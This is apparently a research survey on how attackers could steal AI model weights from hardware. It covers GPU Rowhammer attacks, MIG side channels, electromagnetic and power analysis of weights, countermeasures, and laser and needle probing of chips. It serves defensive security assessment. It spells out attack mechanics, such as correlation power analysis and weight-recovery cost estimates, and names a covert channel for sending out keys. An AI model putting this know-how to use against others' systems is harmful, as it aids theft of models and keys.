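The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026 and gives 15 November as the release date for the exploit code. OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, notes that GPUThor has no CVE. Lin and colleagues suggest stronger error correction and memory that counts how often each row is activated, but buyers would have to wait for new hardware to get either.

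### Why HBM has resisted so far

Every successful attack in the table worked on GDDR6, the memory used in many workstation and gaming cards, but most of the largest models run on accelerators with HBM.

| Attack | Memory with bit flips | Memory without bit flips | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | GDDR6 (RTX A6000) | HBM2e (A100); GDDR6 (laptop RTX 3080) | Damage to another program's weights |
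| GDDRHammer and GeForge | GDDR6 (including RTX A6000) | GDDR6X and GDDR7 | Access to GPU memory, and to host memory with the IOMMU off |
| *GPUBreach* | GDDR6 (RTX A6000) | GDDR6 (laptop RTX 3080, L4) | Access to GPU memory; administrator rights with the IOMMU on |
| GPUThor | GDDR6 (RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000) | HBM2 (A30); GDDR6X (RTX 4090); newer GDDR6 cards | The same access with ECC on |

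*New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* (Tom's Hardware) reports tests of the two attacks on 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory, most of which were vulnerable. GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060.

HBM may need more activations before a bit flips, or it may have defences that these attacks do not evade. *GPUHammer* also notes that error correction inside the memory chips can hide single flips. Still, Olgun and colleagues flipped bits in HBM2 in a 2023 laboratory study, using a test board that gave them direct control of the memory, which a program on a GPU does not have. NVIDIA said in a July 2025 notice that several generations of its GPUs, including Hopper and Blackwell, may be vulnerable. The two HBM accelerators in the table, the A100 and A30, use older memory than the HBM3 and HBM3E in those generations, so the lack of flips in them is weak evidence about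 current hardware.

For now, the attacks are a practical threat to a small proprietary model on a shared workstation card. An A6000 has 48 GB of memory, enough for a model of about 20 billion parameters at 16 bits. The threat to a 1 TB model on HBM accelerators depends on a result that nobody has published.

The papers differ on whether stronger isolation would stop the attacks. *GPUHammer* argues that confidential computing mode and partitioning with Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) both keep different customers' data in separate memory banks. That blocks an attack that flips bits in the victim's data. *GPUBreach* flips bits in the attacker's own page tables and lists the effect of both features as unknown. For MIG, "unknown" is the safer answer because separate banks alone do not stop a corrupted page table from pointing elsewhere in memory.

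Confidential computing mode prevents attacks by co-tenants because it keeps other customers off the GPU, and exclusive use without that mode does the same. But an exclusive machine can still run a hostile program, for example if an intruder takes over a minor service running beside the model, or if the owner lets users run their own code there. Lin and colleagues assumed a single-customer machine of this kind for their attack on ECC. Keeping untrusted code off the GPU is therefore as important as keeping other customers off it.

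### PAGE404

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, October 2026) describes an attack that works on a Hopper GPU, though it reveals much less. The attack targets NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a Hopper GPU to a CPU. Hardware counters track how often the GPU uses each page in the CPU's memory, and the driver moves a page to the GPU's memory once its count reaches a threshold.

The researchers found that MIG partitions share these counters. A program in one partition can push another program's pages out of the counters. It can also learn about the other program's activity by checking whether its own pages still move on time. The partitions also share the driver, so activity in one partition delays page movements in the other.

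With PAGE404, the researchers used the delays to identify a victim's language model with roughly 90 percent accuracy and to estimate the length of its text to within 4.6 tokens on average. The attack does not expose the contents of the victim's memory. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several other attacks across MIG partitions that identify a model, its sequence lengths or attributes of a prompt. Knowing which model a victim runs may help an attacker choose a target, but it gives them none of the weights.

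Two cooperating programs can also use the counters to send each other data, at about 8,500 bits per second. An attacker who already had a program inside the victim's partition, with access to the weights, could send them out this way. Sending a 14 GB model would take about five months, but a 256-bit model key would take 0.03 seconds, so the channel is a more realistic threat to keys than to weights.

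NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who distrust each other do not share NVLink. They reply that their attack does not need shared NVLink. NVIDIA is right that the leak is coarse, but MIG still fails to provide the isolation that customers expect. Exclusive use of the GH200 prevents the demonstrated attack because it removes the neighbouring partition. Confidential computing mode should also prevent it when the whole GPU is assigned to one virtual machine, which would also have its own driver.

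## Recovering weights from electromagnetic and power measurements

Exclusive use of an accelerator keeps other customers' programs away from the weights, but the machine's operator can still measure the chip while it runs. A transistor draws current when it switches, and changing currents create electromagnetic fields. Which transistors switch depends partly on the numbers in the calculation, so a recording of the chip's power use or emissions contains a weak signal that depends on the weights. Researchers have used such recordings to recover thousands of exact weights from small NVIDIA GPUs, but the method requires conditions that large language models mostly do not meet.

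### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

Correlation analysis recovers a weight from many traces, because noise from the rest of the chip hides any one multiplication in a single trace. The attacker runs the network many times on different known inputs, guesses the weight, and checks how well the guess explains the differences between the traces. *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model* (Brier, Clavier and Olivier, 2004) described the method as a way to extract cryptographic keys.

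A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. The chip does this in steps and keeps a running total, called a partial sum:

s_j = s_{j−1} + w_j x_j

Here x_j is an input the attacker knows and w_j is the secret weight. If the attacker also knows the previous total, s_{j−1}, every candidate for w_j implies a particular new total. When the chip writes the new total over the old one in a register, some bits flip, and each flip uses a little energy. The number of flipped bits is the Hamming distance between the two totals:

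h = HD(s_{j−1}, s_j)

The number of 1s in the new total, called its Hamming weight, sometimes predicts the signal better, for example when the chip sends the value along a set of wires.

The attacker computes h for every trace i and every candidate weight w, then compares these predictions with the measured signal t at the moment when the chip uses that weight. Pearson's correlation coefficient scores the match from −1 to 1:

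ρ(w) = Σ(h_i − h̄)(t_i − t̄) / √[Σ(h_i − h̄)² × Σ(t_i − t̄)²]

The bars denote averages over all traces. The attacker takes the candidate with the highest correlation as the weight, computes the new total from it, and uses that total to find the next weight.

Suppose the running total is 6 (000110 in binary) and the secret weight is 3. The attacker records one trace for each of the inputs 2, 5, 7, 8 and 9. For input 7, a weight of 3 makes the new total 6 + 3 × 7 = 27 (011011), which differs from 000110 in four bits. The table shows the predictions for four candidate weights alongside invented measurements.

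| | Input 2 | Input 5 | Input 7 | Input 8 | Input 9 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured signal | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 4.0 | |
| Bit flips if the weight is 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.32 |
| Bit flips if the weight is 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Bit flips if the weight is 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.99 |
| Bit flips if the weight is 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.66 |

Five traces are enough here because the example has very little noise. On a real GPU, even the correct candidate has a tiny correlation. With N traces, the correlation for an unrelated candidate scatters around zero by about 1/√N, which is 0.0002 for 20 million traces. The correct candidate has to stand out from that scatter, so a correlation half as large requires four times as many traces. An accelerator performing 20 steps a second would produce 20 million traces in about 12 days.

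The first attacks of this kind on neural networks targeted microcontrollers, the simple processors in household devices. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers in 2019 recovered weights by correlation analysis, identified activation functions from their timing, and counted layers and neurons by looking at the traces.

### BarraCUDA

GPUs are harder targets than microcontrollers because they run many threads at once and the timing of those threads varies. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to report recovering a network's weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. The researchers attacked the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small NVIDIA modules for devices such as cameras and robots.

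They assumed that the attacker knows the network's architecture, can open the device and has an identical one to practise on. On the practice device, they studied NVIDIA's compiled code to learn the order in which the GPU adds up the products. They then ran networks with weights they had chosen, to find when each weight affects the signal.

The target was EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier, with random weights in place of trained ones.

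| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect and align the traces | 11 to 12 days | 2 days |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The 16-bit attack was limited to values between −5 and 5, which leaves about 35,000 candidates per weight. At six minutes per parameter, recovering all 9,564 takes about 40 days of computing, though several GPUs can share the work. The attacker needs to collect the traces only once, because the same recordings can be used for every weight they cover.

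EfficientNet-B0 has millions of parameters, so the attack recovered less than 1 percent of the model. Horvath and colleagues say that extracting all of it would exceed their computing resources but not those of a well-funded company or state.

On the Orin Nano, recovering the second layer's weights was already impractical. The GPU's 8-bit instruction multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds all four products to a running total before writing it to a register. The first layer used only one of the four places, so each new total depended on one unknown weight. In later layers, each new total depends on four unknown weights that the attacker has to guess together, which raises the number of candidates from 256 to 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion.

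An attacker who controls the inputs can avoid this problem by setting three of the four to zero, which removes three of the products. This worked on a separate one-layer network with 784 inputs and 512 neurons, where about 300,000 traces were enough on average. But the attacker controls only the first layer's inputs. For deeper layers, Horvath and colleagues suggest two methods, though they did not test either. The attacker could search for inputs that lead to zeros in the right places, or record traces for many random inputs and keep those where zeros occur. Common activation functions would help because they turn negative numbers into zeros.

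NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which a developer cannot do when the model runs on the attacker's premises.

### Kraken

BarraCUDA attacked the GPU's general-purpose cores, but large models do most of their arithmetic on Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices in one instruction. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2026) extended the attack to Tensor Cores on the Jetson Orin Nano. It recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network (32 filters of nine 8-bit weights each).

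They made better use of each trace by counting more of the activity that depends on a given weight. GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps. In the attacked layer, one Tensor Core instruction multiplies the same weights by 16 sets of inputs at the same time. BarraCUDA's method would predict the bit flips in one of the 16 resulting totals and treat the other 15 as noise. Kraken predicts all of them and adds them up:

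P(w) = HD(s₁, s₁′) + HD(s₂, s₂′) + … + HD(s₁₆, s₁₆′)

Each s is an old total, and each s′ is the total that replaces it. If the 16 contributions are equally strong and independent, predicting all of them instead of one quadruples the correlation and cuts the number of traces needed by a factor of 16.

The network also uses each weight repeatedly as a filter moves across the image. Kraken combines the signals from two or three of these uses, a technique that cryptographers developed to defeat masking. In the best example, the correct weight ranked first among the candidates after about 10,000 traces.

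The paper gives two different averages for the method without this combination, 300,000 traces and 100,000 traces. It contrasts them with the millions that BarraCUDA needed, but those were for 16-bit weights on the older Jetson Nano. For 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano, BarraCUDA needed only about 300,000 on average. Kraken's improvement on the Orin Nano is therefore smaller than the paper suggests, although Kraken's target used Tensor Cores and ran at a higher clock speed.

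Kraken also relied on chosen inputs, again setting three of every four to zero. Without chosen inputs, the attacker would have to guess 32 bits at a time and would probably need more traces. The first weight in each filter is hard to recover even with chosen inputs. When the total starts at zero, weights of 3 and 6 produce the same number of 1s for every positive input, because doubling a binary number only shifts its bits. Horvath and colleagues recommend guessing the first two weights together.

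### One metre away, through glass

The same study tested whether an attacker could record weight leakage from a distance. The target was an RTX 4090, a large consumer GPU, running Llama 3.2 1B, a public language model with about a billion parameters. The antenna was 100 cm from the chip, with a pane of glass in between.

On this GPU, each total that reaches a register depends on eight 16-bit weights. The researchers assumed the attacker already knew seven of them and searched 5,106 candidates for the eighth. They recorded 4,000 different inputs 500 times each to average out noise, for a total of 2 million traces.

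The results cover one weight in each of three matrices in the model's first layer. Out of 5,106 candidates, the correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. A correct value would land in the top 12 by luck only about 0.2 percent of the time, so the test is good evidence that information about weights reaches the antenna. But this is not enough to steal the weights, because an attacker would not know which of the leading candidates to choose.

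The assumption about the other seven weights is also a large one. Without it, the attacker would also have to guess the 32-bit sum of the other seven products. That would multiply the number of candidates per weight by 4.3 billion, to about 2 × 10¹³. The sum would also have to stay the same in every trace. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the leak at a distance is not yet practical.

### Why language models resist chosen inputs

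An attacker can set an image classifier's input pixels to zero, but cannot directly set the numbers a language model computes on. The model first replaces each input token with a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding. Llama 3.2 1B has 128,256 tokens, each with an embedding of 2,048 numbers. The attacker can choose which embeddings enter the model but cannot edit them, so they cannot set seven of every eight numbers to zero or hold those seven constant while varying the eighth.

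Horvath and colleagues conclude that chosen-input attacks will not work on language models. An attacker would have to target individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores before the products are added together, and NVIDIA does not publish how the Tensor Cores add them. The researchers left this for future work.

Correlation analysis requires known inputs. The Kraken test could assume known embeddings because Llama is public, but a proprietary model's embeddings are themselves secret weights. An embedding table the size of Llama's holds 263 million numbers, and the model looks them up instead of multiplying them by anything the attacker knows. The attacker would need some other way to recover the table before starting correlation analysis.

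After that, the attacker would have to work layer by layer, because they calculate each layer's inputs from the weights recovered so far. A few small errors would only weaken the later predictions, but many errors, or a few very large ones, would make them useless.

### Larger chips, batches and cooling

A GPU divides its work among processor units called streaming multiprocessors. The Jetson Nano has one, the Orin Nano has eight, and NVIDIA's H100 has 132. More units mean more noise, but perhaps not enough to stop the attack. If a sensor picks up all the units equally and each adds independent noise, the number of traces the attack needs grows in proportion to the number of units. An attack that needs 300,000 traces with eight units would then need about 5 million with 132, which a model running 20 steps a second produces in about three days.

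This simple estimate leaves out the work of finding a usable signal on a much larger chip. Horvath and colleagues did not test a data-centre GPU, but they expect that an attacker would have to examine each of its units separately and might need several probes recording at once, which would raise the cost.

Servers also process requests in batches. On the Orin Nano, raising the batch size from one image to 16 increased the number of threads from 512 to 7,232, but the number of traces needed rose only to about 500,000. The module can run only a limited number of threads at once, so the larger batch mostly made the computation longer.

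In a real service, a batch mixes requests from different users, so an attacker who knows only their own prompts has to treat the others as noise. The RTX 4090 tests avoided this by repeating one input throughout the batch. An operator could nearly reproduce those conditions by taking the machine out of service and sending it only their own prompts. A batch full of known prompts would help, because the chip multiplies each weight by many known inputs and Kraken's method can add up their effects.

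Cooling is a more practical obstacle. The BarraCUDA experiments replaced the heatsinks on both modules with a fan. A data-centre accelerator produces far more heat, and its heatsink or cold plate covers the package where a close-range probe would go. Horvath and colleagues warn that removing the cooler from even a consumer card could easily damage the card or make it shut down. An antenna at a distance avoids the cooler but receives a weaker signal. A chiplet implanted in the package would also avoid the cooler, though only simulations support that idea.

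### How long would a trillion weights take?

At six minutes per weight, recovering a trillion weights would take about 11 million years on one GPU. The work divides easily, so 11 million GPUs could do it in a year. That is about 100 billion GPU-hours, or $10 billion at an assumed 10 cents an hour. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) puts the cost of training models such as GPT-4 at over $100 million, so at this speed, training a model would probably be cheaper than stealing its weights.

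The six minutes are not a fundamental limit. The 8-bit attack had far fewer candidates and traces than the 16-bit attack, yet still took five minutes per weight. This suggests most of the time went on something other than testing candidates, perhaps reading the traces from storage. Twenty million traces with 400,000 measurements each fill 8 TB at one byte per measurement.

The table gives rough times for one consumer GPU to recover a trillion weights. The first row uses BarraCUDA's reported speed. The other rows include only the arithmetic for the correlations. They assume 32 measurement points per trace, as in BarraCUDA's software, and a GPU that performs 15 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second.

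| Case | Candidates per weight | Traces | Time for a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA, reported speed | About 35,000 | Up to 20 million | 11 million years |
| BarraCUDA, arithmetic only | About 35,000 | 20 million | 48,000 years |
| Kraken's best example | 256 | 10,000 | 63 days |
| Language model, other weights unknown | 2 × 10¹³ | 4,000 averaged recordings | 6 billion years |

The 63-day figure assumes that every weight is as easy to recover as the easiest one in a small test, with chosen inputs and a clean signal. Those conditions do not hold for any large language model. The 6-billion-year figure is also optimistic for the attacker, but for a different reason: 4,000 averaged recordings did not reliably identify a weight even among 5,106 candidates.

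The enormous range means that computing time alone is poor protection. Parallel computing alone will not make the calculation feasible, but it could become feasible almost at once if someone found a way to isolate the effect of each weight inside a Tensor Core. The 11-million-year figure describes one implementation from 2023, so it should reassure a developer less than the difficulty of obtaining known, controllable inputs.

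An attacker could also use the same measurements to target the AES key that protects the weights in transit. The measurements let the attacker guess the key one byte at a time, so a 256-bit key requires 32 searches of 256 candidates each, instead of one search through 2^256 possible keys. Researchers have attacked AES through its emissions, including from a distance, but there is no well-known public attack of this kind on the decryption engine of a data-centre accelerator.

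### Fine-tuning adapters

Some valuable models contain far fewer secret weights. Many companies take a public model and adapt it using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's matrices, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are thin matrices. If W has d rows and d columns and the adapter has rank r, then B and A together contain only 2dr weights. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, that is 65,536 weights, or 0.4 percent of the 16.8 million in W.

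An adapter covering 64 such matrices has about 4.2 million weights. At six minutes per weight, recovery would take 48 years on one GPU, or about three months on 200 GPUs. Horvath and colleagues make the same general argument without giving an adapter size. The public base model also supplies the embeddings, so the attacker knows the inputs to the first layer. However, the attacker still cannot edit those inputs, and nobody has yet recovered an adapter this way.

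Serving software sometimes adds BA to W in advance, so that the accelerator holds only the combined matrix. This gives less protection than it seems to, because r rows and r columns of a rank-r matrix generally determine the rest. The attacker would still need only about 65,500 of the 16.8 million entries. Rounding the combined weights to 16 bits would blur the small changes, so the attacker would need more entries to compensate.

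Adapters are therefore the most plausible target for this method, but the threat is to companies that fine-tune public models. Someone stealing a proprietary model would also have to recover the base weights, unless they already had an earlier copy.

### What leaks more easily than weights

Emissions and power use reveal a network's architecture much more easily than its weights. Each type of layer puts a different load on the chip for a different length of time, and a simple sensor can detect these differences. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) measured the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable with a $3 sensor. They trained a neural network to recognise the layers and recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks. A second stage estimated settings such as filter sizes with 96 to 97 percent accuracy.

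Their signal varied with the type of operation, not the values being processed, so it contained no usable information about weights. They rebuilt seven well-known image classifiers from the recordings, but had to train the copies themselves. The copies performed about as well as the originals, although an attacker who can train a model from scratch has much less reason to steal one.

Some attacks need no external sensor, because software can read the processor's own power measurements. *DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) read the energy counters of ordinary server CPUs about a thousand times a second and recovered the layer structure of 1,152 unfamiliar networks with 99.75 percent accuracy. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used the power and temperature readings of an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU. With only seven readings a second, it identified the family of a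 language or vision model with over 89 percent accuracy on average. A GPU can do trillions of operations between two readings, so this method reveals a model's size and type but not its weights. NVIDIA told the researchers that operators should disable these readings for confidential computing.

Knowing the architecture is still useful to a weight thief, since both BarraCUDA and Kraken assume it.

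Emissions can also reveal the words a model generates. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues recorded emissions from a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, as it ran a version of Llama 3.2 1B on its CPU. After training on about 1,700 traces for each of 50 sensitive words, such as the names of illnesses, their system identified with 97.2 percent accuracy which of those words the model was generating.

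Words outside the training set were much harder to identify. The correct word had a median rank of 54 among 128,256 tokens and never reached the top five. The researchers also reconstructed prompts, and 88.7 percent of the reconstructions contained the secret word. But every test prompt was a request to say "hello" followed by one word, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary conversations. The attack on unfamiliar words multiplies a recovered vector by the model's final weight matrix, so it works only if that matrix is public. The attack threatens users' privacy but does not recover weights.

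### Shuffling

An attacker has to know when the chip uses each weight to line up predictions with measurements. Shuffling hides this timing by performing the multiplications in a new random order every time. If a multiplication is equally likely to happen at any of M moments, the signal at one moment matches the prediction in only one trace out of M. The correlation falls by a factor of M, so the attacker needs about M² times as many traces. Adding up the signal over all M moments can reduce this to about M times as many.

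With M = 100, the second approach would raise the number of traces from 300,000 to 30 million. A model running 20 steps a second would produce that many in 17 days.

The shuffling itself can also leak. The usual algorithm, Fisher–Yates, goes through a list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen one. To choose it, the program divides a random number r by i + 1 and keeps the remainder:

j = r mod (i + 1)

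*BlackJack* (2023) reports that the chip's power use during this division reveals j, so an attacker can undo every swap and put the pieces of the trace back in order. *BlackJack* proposes shuffling in dedicated hardware instead. Puškáč and colleagues keep the shuffling in software but disguise j with secret multipliers and avoid dividing any number that would reveal it. Their version, tested on a microcontroller, takes 4 percent longer than ordinary shuffling for a layer of 100 neurons and 0.49 percent longer for 1,000. On an accelerator, software could shuffle the blocks of a matrix, but not the products within a single Tensor Core instruction.

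A related defence, MACPruning, randomly skips weights that have little effect on the output. This shifts the timing of the rest and makes the partial sums unpredictable. In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) found that skipped, unimportant and important weights left visibly different patterns in a microcontroller's trace. They sorted the patterns, discarded the unimportant ones and ran an ordinary correlation attack on the rest. Among the first eight weights of each neuron, they recovered 96 percent of the important ones.

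Casalino and colleagues had to write their own version of MACPruning because its inventors had not released the code. A more careful version could remove the visible patterns, but they argue that it would still fail because the program never skips the important weights. An attacker can look for the weights that affect every trace, which are also the ones most worth stealing.

### Masking

Masking hides the inputs to each multiplication from the attacker. For every run, the chip picks a fresh random number r for each input x and splits the calculation in two:

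Σ w x = Σ w (x − r) + Σ w r

The chip computes the two sums separately. The attacker knows x but not r, so they cannot predict the bit flips in either sum. Masking has a stronger theoretical basis than shuffling because researchers can prove that it works under certain conditions.

It is also expensive. The chip has to do every multiplication twice, and steps such as activation functions need special circuits because they do not split so neatly. Published designs run on FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits, and pay the price in different ways:

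- *MaskedNet* (2019) reports that the time for one run rose from 3,192 to 7,248 clock cycles.
- *BoMaNet* (2020), the first design to mask an entire network, reports a delay of only 3.5 percent but 5.9 times the chip area. Puškáč and colleagues give the delay as 3.5 times, which appears to be a misreading.
- *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) cites a third design with 64 percent more area and an energy overhead of 5.5 times.

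These are small networks, some with single-bit weights, so the figures do not transfer directly to a large accelerator. Doubling the multiplications there might add less overhead than it seems when memory is the bottleneck, because the chip could fetch each weight once and use it for both sums. The number format is a greater difficulty. A random mask hides a value completely only if the arithmetic wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Floating-point numbers do not wrap around, and adding a large random number to a small one loses precision.

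An attacker can still attack a masked network by combining the signals from the two sums, which together depend on the known input, but this takes many more traces. Puškáč and colleagues also mention a masked network that researchers broke through power leakage caused by heat.

### Shielding

A metal enclosure weakens the emissions that leave a machine. Horvath and colleagues say that metallic shielding would solve the problem of leakage at a distance without masking or shuffling. Shielding does not slow computation, and it is the obvious defence against an attacker in the next room.

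Shielding protects much less against an operator, who can open the enclosure and place a sensor inside. It also does not block signals that travel out along the power supply, which need separate filters. An operator can compensate for deliberate noise by collecting more traces.

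## Opening the chip and probing the processor die

Shielding and noise weaken the signals that reach an antenna, but an operator can open the package and read the processor die directly. Chip makers use microscopes, ion beams and lasers to find faults in their products, and researchers have used the same tools to extract keys and other small secrets from chips. A model's weights are much harder to extract this way, because the die holds only a small part of them at a time.

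### What an opened package exposes

A die's transistors form a thin layer at its front, under many layers of metal wiring that block the view. The back is plain silicon. Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues explain in *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) that silicon transmits infrared light with wavelengths above about 1.1 µm, so a microscope can observe the transistors from behind.

Decapping usually means removing the plastic that covers the die in older packages. Manufacturers now mount most advanced processors face down, a design called flip-chip, so the back of the silicon is already on top. To expose an accelerator's die, an attacker mainly has to take off the cooler and any metal lid, but keeping the chip working afterwards is harder.

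### Touching a wire with a needle

The most direct method is to touch a wire inside the running chip with a microscopic needle and record the wire's voltage. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) explains that the needles are large compared with the wires and the gaps between them. Attackers therefore use a focused ion beam to reach the wire or connect it to a larger contact. The beam can remove obstructing circuitry with a precision of 5 nm. If this damages nothing important, the chip keeps running and the needle picks up data as fast as the wire carries it.

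The number of needles limits this method. The most advanced commercial station that Krachenfels and colleagues knew of in 2020 had eight. Skorobogatov judged in *Deep dip teardown of tubeless insulin pump* (2017) that connecting the internal data bus to the surface would be "quite a challenging task", even on an old chip with 0.25 µm features and five layers of metal.

Eight needles would have to move 1,024 times to cover the 8,192 HBM data lines of one Blackwell package, or 4,096 times for a 1 TB model on four packages. Most moves would require new ion-beam edits, any of which could ruin the chip.

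### Watching data move with a laser

An attacker can use a laser to measure a transistor's voltage without touching it. The voltage slightly changes the infrared light the transistor reflects, so a beam held on one spot shows how the voltage there changes over time. The effect is weak, so the chip has to repeat the same operation many times while the attacker averages the recordings. The attacker can also sweep the beam across the die to find the circuits that switch at a particular frequency.

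Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017), in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, used this method on a commercial FPGA, which loads its design from an encrypted file and decrypts it on the die. They recovered the decrypted design data rather than the key. They took less than ten working days to do the optical analysis and work out the relevant parts of the hardware, and they did not have to prepare the silicon.

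The FPGA was made with 28 nm technology, while the microscope could resolve only about 1 µm. This was enough because an attacker needs only a signal that differs between 0 and 1, not a sharp picture of each transistor.

### Imaging stored bits

Other laser methods read stored data while it is not changing. Each on-chip memory cell contains two pairs of transistors, and the stored bit determines which transistor in each pair is on. In laser logic state imaging, the attacker varies the supply voltage slightly at a known frequency. Laser light reflected from the transistors that are on varies at the same frequency, while the others give little signal. One scan reveals the stored bits, but they must not change during the scan, so the attacker usually has to stop the chip's clock.

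In 2020, Krachenfels and colleagues used this method on a 60 nm FPGA running AES with masking, a defence that splits each secret into random shares. They read the three shares of a 128-bit key, 384 bits, in about 65 minutes. Reading the 640 bits of a five-share version took 108 minutes. They recovered every bit correctly and combined the shares to get the key, which shows that masking gives little protection when an attacker can read all the shares at once.

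The researchers knew where the key was in those tests. To find a key without knowing its location, they imaged 720 register bits at each of 12 successive clock steps, which took 24 hours. A program then searched for the arrangement of bits that fitted the rules of AES and found the key in under two hours. The researchers still needed to know how the circuit scheduled its calculations.

Thermal laser stimulation heats one transistor at a time with a laser instead of measuring reflected light. The heat creates a tiny voltage that changes the memory's supply current by an amount that depends on the stored bit. The method needs a power supply with very little noise, so it works best when most of the chip is off. Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues used it on the battery-powered key memory of a 20 nm FPGA in *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*. *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation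 for Data Extraction and Key Readout* (2020) reports that a cheaper setup could distinguish individual bits in a microcontroller's memory.

*Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues, 2021) shows how to automate reading a key from images of a chip. The researchers stored random keys on a practice chip, imaged each one, and trained neural networks to read the bits without using the chip's layout. Taking one thermal image of the 20 nm FPGA's 288 memory bits took about two minutes. Imaging all 8,192 bits of a 180 nm microcontroller's memory with laser logic state imaging took 13 minutes.

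The networks read new images from the practice chip, but the researchers did not test them on a second chip. The networks also needed about eight times as many training images when random data surrounded the key. Weights would always have other changing data around them, so the result for an isolated key is a poor guide to reading a full cache.

### Freezing a chip that controls its own clock

Many secure chips generate their clock internally, so an attacker cannot simply switch it off. In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) stopped such clocks by suddenly lowering the supply voltage. Below a certain voltage, transistors can no longer drive one another and the circuits stop switching, but the memory cells keep their contents. The chip's sensors failed to erase the secrets in time, because erasing also requires a working clock.

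The researchers demonstrated this on 28 nm FPGAs. They took about 35 minutes to read a one-bit register by laser, even after narrowing the search to a small area. They also recovered one byte of a masked AES key without opening the chip, by sending radio-frequency signals into its power wiring and measuring the reflections. This required 20,000 practice measurements.

### Faint light and electron beams

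Transistors occasionally emit photons when they switch, and a sensitive infrared camera can record them from the back of a running chip. Researchers have used these emissions to attack unprotected AES and RSA, but a single switching event is so unlikely to produce light that the chip must repeat the operation many times. Mitard and colleagues give a typical exposure of five seconds or more. An accelerator running 20 steps a second could read all its weights 100 times in five seconds, and an ordinary camera would blend the light from all of those reads. An attacker would need a detector that also records when each photon arrives.

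Electron microscopy can read a chip that no longer works. In *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM*, Skorobogatov and Vertal (2026) recovered the contents of a memory chip from a van's airbag controller. An electrical surge had burned holes in the package and melted gold into the silicon. They removed the silicon from the back and imaged the electric charge in each memory cell. To learn which cell held which bit, they first did the same to blank chips that they had filled with known data.

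Skorobogatov and Vertal recovered all 16 KB. The chip stored six check bits for every 32 data bits, and these revealed no errors. The method destroys the chip, and they expect it to be harder on chips with larger memories or manufacturing processes finer than this chip's 130 nm.

This method works on memory that keeps its charge without power. *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* (2025) describes related electron-beam methods for newer types of non-volatile memory, some of which may require removing layers of the chip. An accelerator loses its weights when the power goes off, so an attacker could not recover them this way.

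| Method | State of the chip during reading | Does the chip survive? | Published result or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle contact | Running | Yes, if the ion-beam edit succeeds | Up to eight wires at once |
| Laser probing | Running the same operation repeatedly | Yes | Decrypted design data from a 28 nm FPGA in under ten working days |
| Laser logic state imaging | Powered, with the data held still | Yes | 384 bits at 60 nm in 65 minutes; 8,192 bits at 180 nm in 13 minutes |
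| Thermal laser stimulation | Powered, with little other activity | Yes | 288 bits at 20 nm in 2 minutes |
| Photon emission | Running the same operation repeatedly | Yes | Keys from unprotected AES and RSA; exposures of 5 seconds or more |
| Electron microscopy | Off | No | 16 KB at 130 nm |

### Small transistors, hidden backs and heat

None of the chips in the table was made with a process as advanced as an accelerator's. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs come from 5 nm-class processes, whose densest memory cells cover about 0.02 µm². A laser spot 1 µm wide would cover nearly 40 of them. Each cell in the 180 nm microcontroller was more than 200 times larger, and bigger than the spot.

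Special lenses can improve the resolution to about 200 nm, according to Krachenfels and colleagues, and failure analysts have used them on 10 nm chips. A spot of that size would still cover one or two of an accelerator's cells. In 2021, Krachenfels and colleagues suggested that image processing might separate the overlapping signals, but had not tested this. They also pointed out that cells do not always shrink with the manufacturing process. For example, the 20 nm FPGA's key cells were larger than the microcontroller's. A key is therefore not necessarily safe on a modern chip, but this point applies less to a GPU's cache, because designers pack its cells as tightly as they can.

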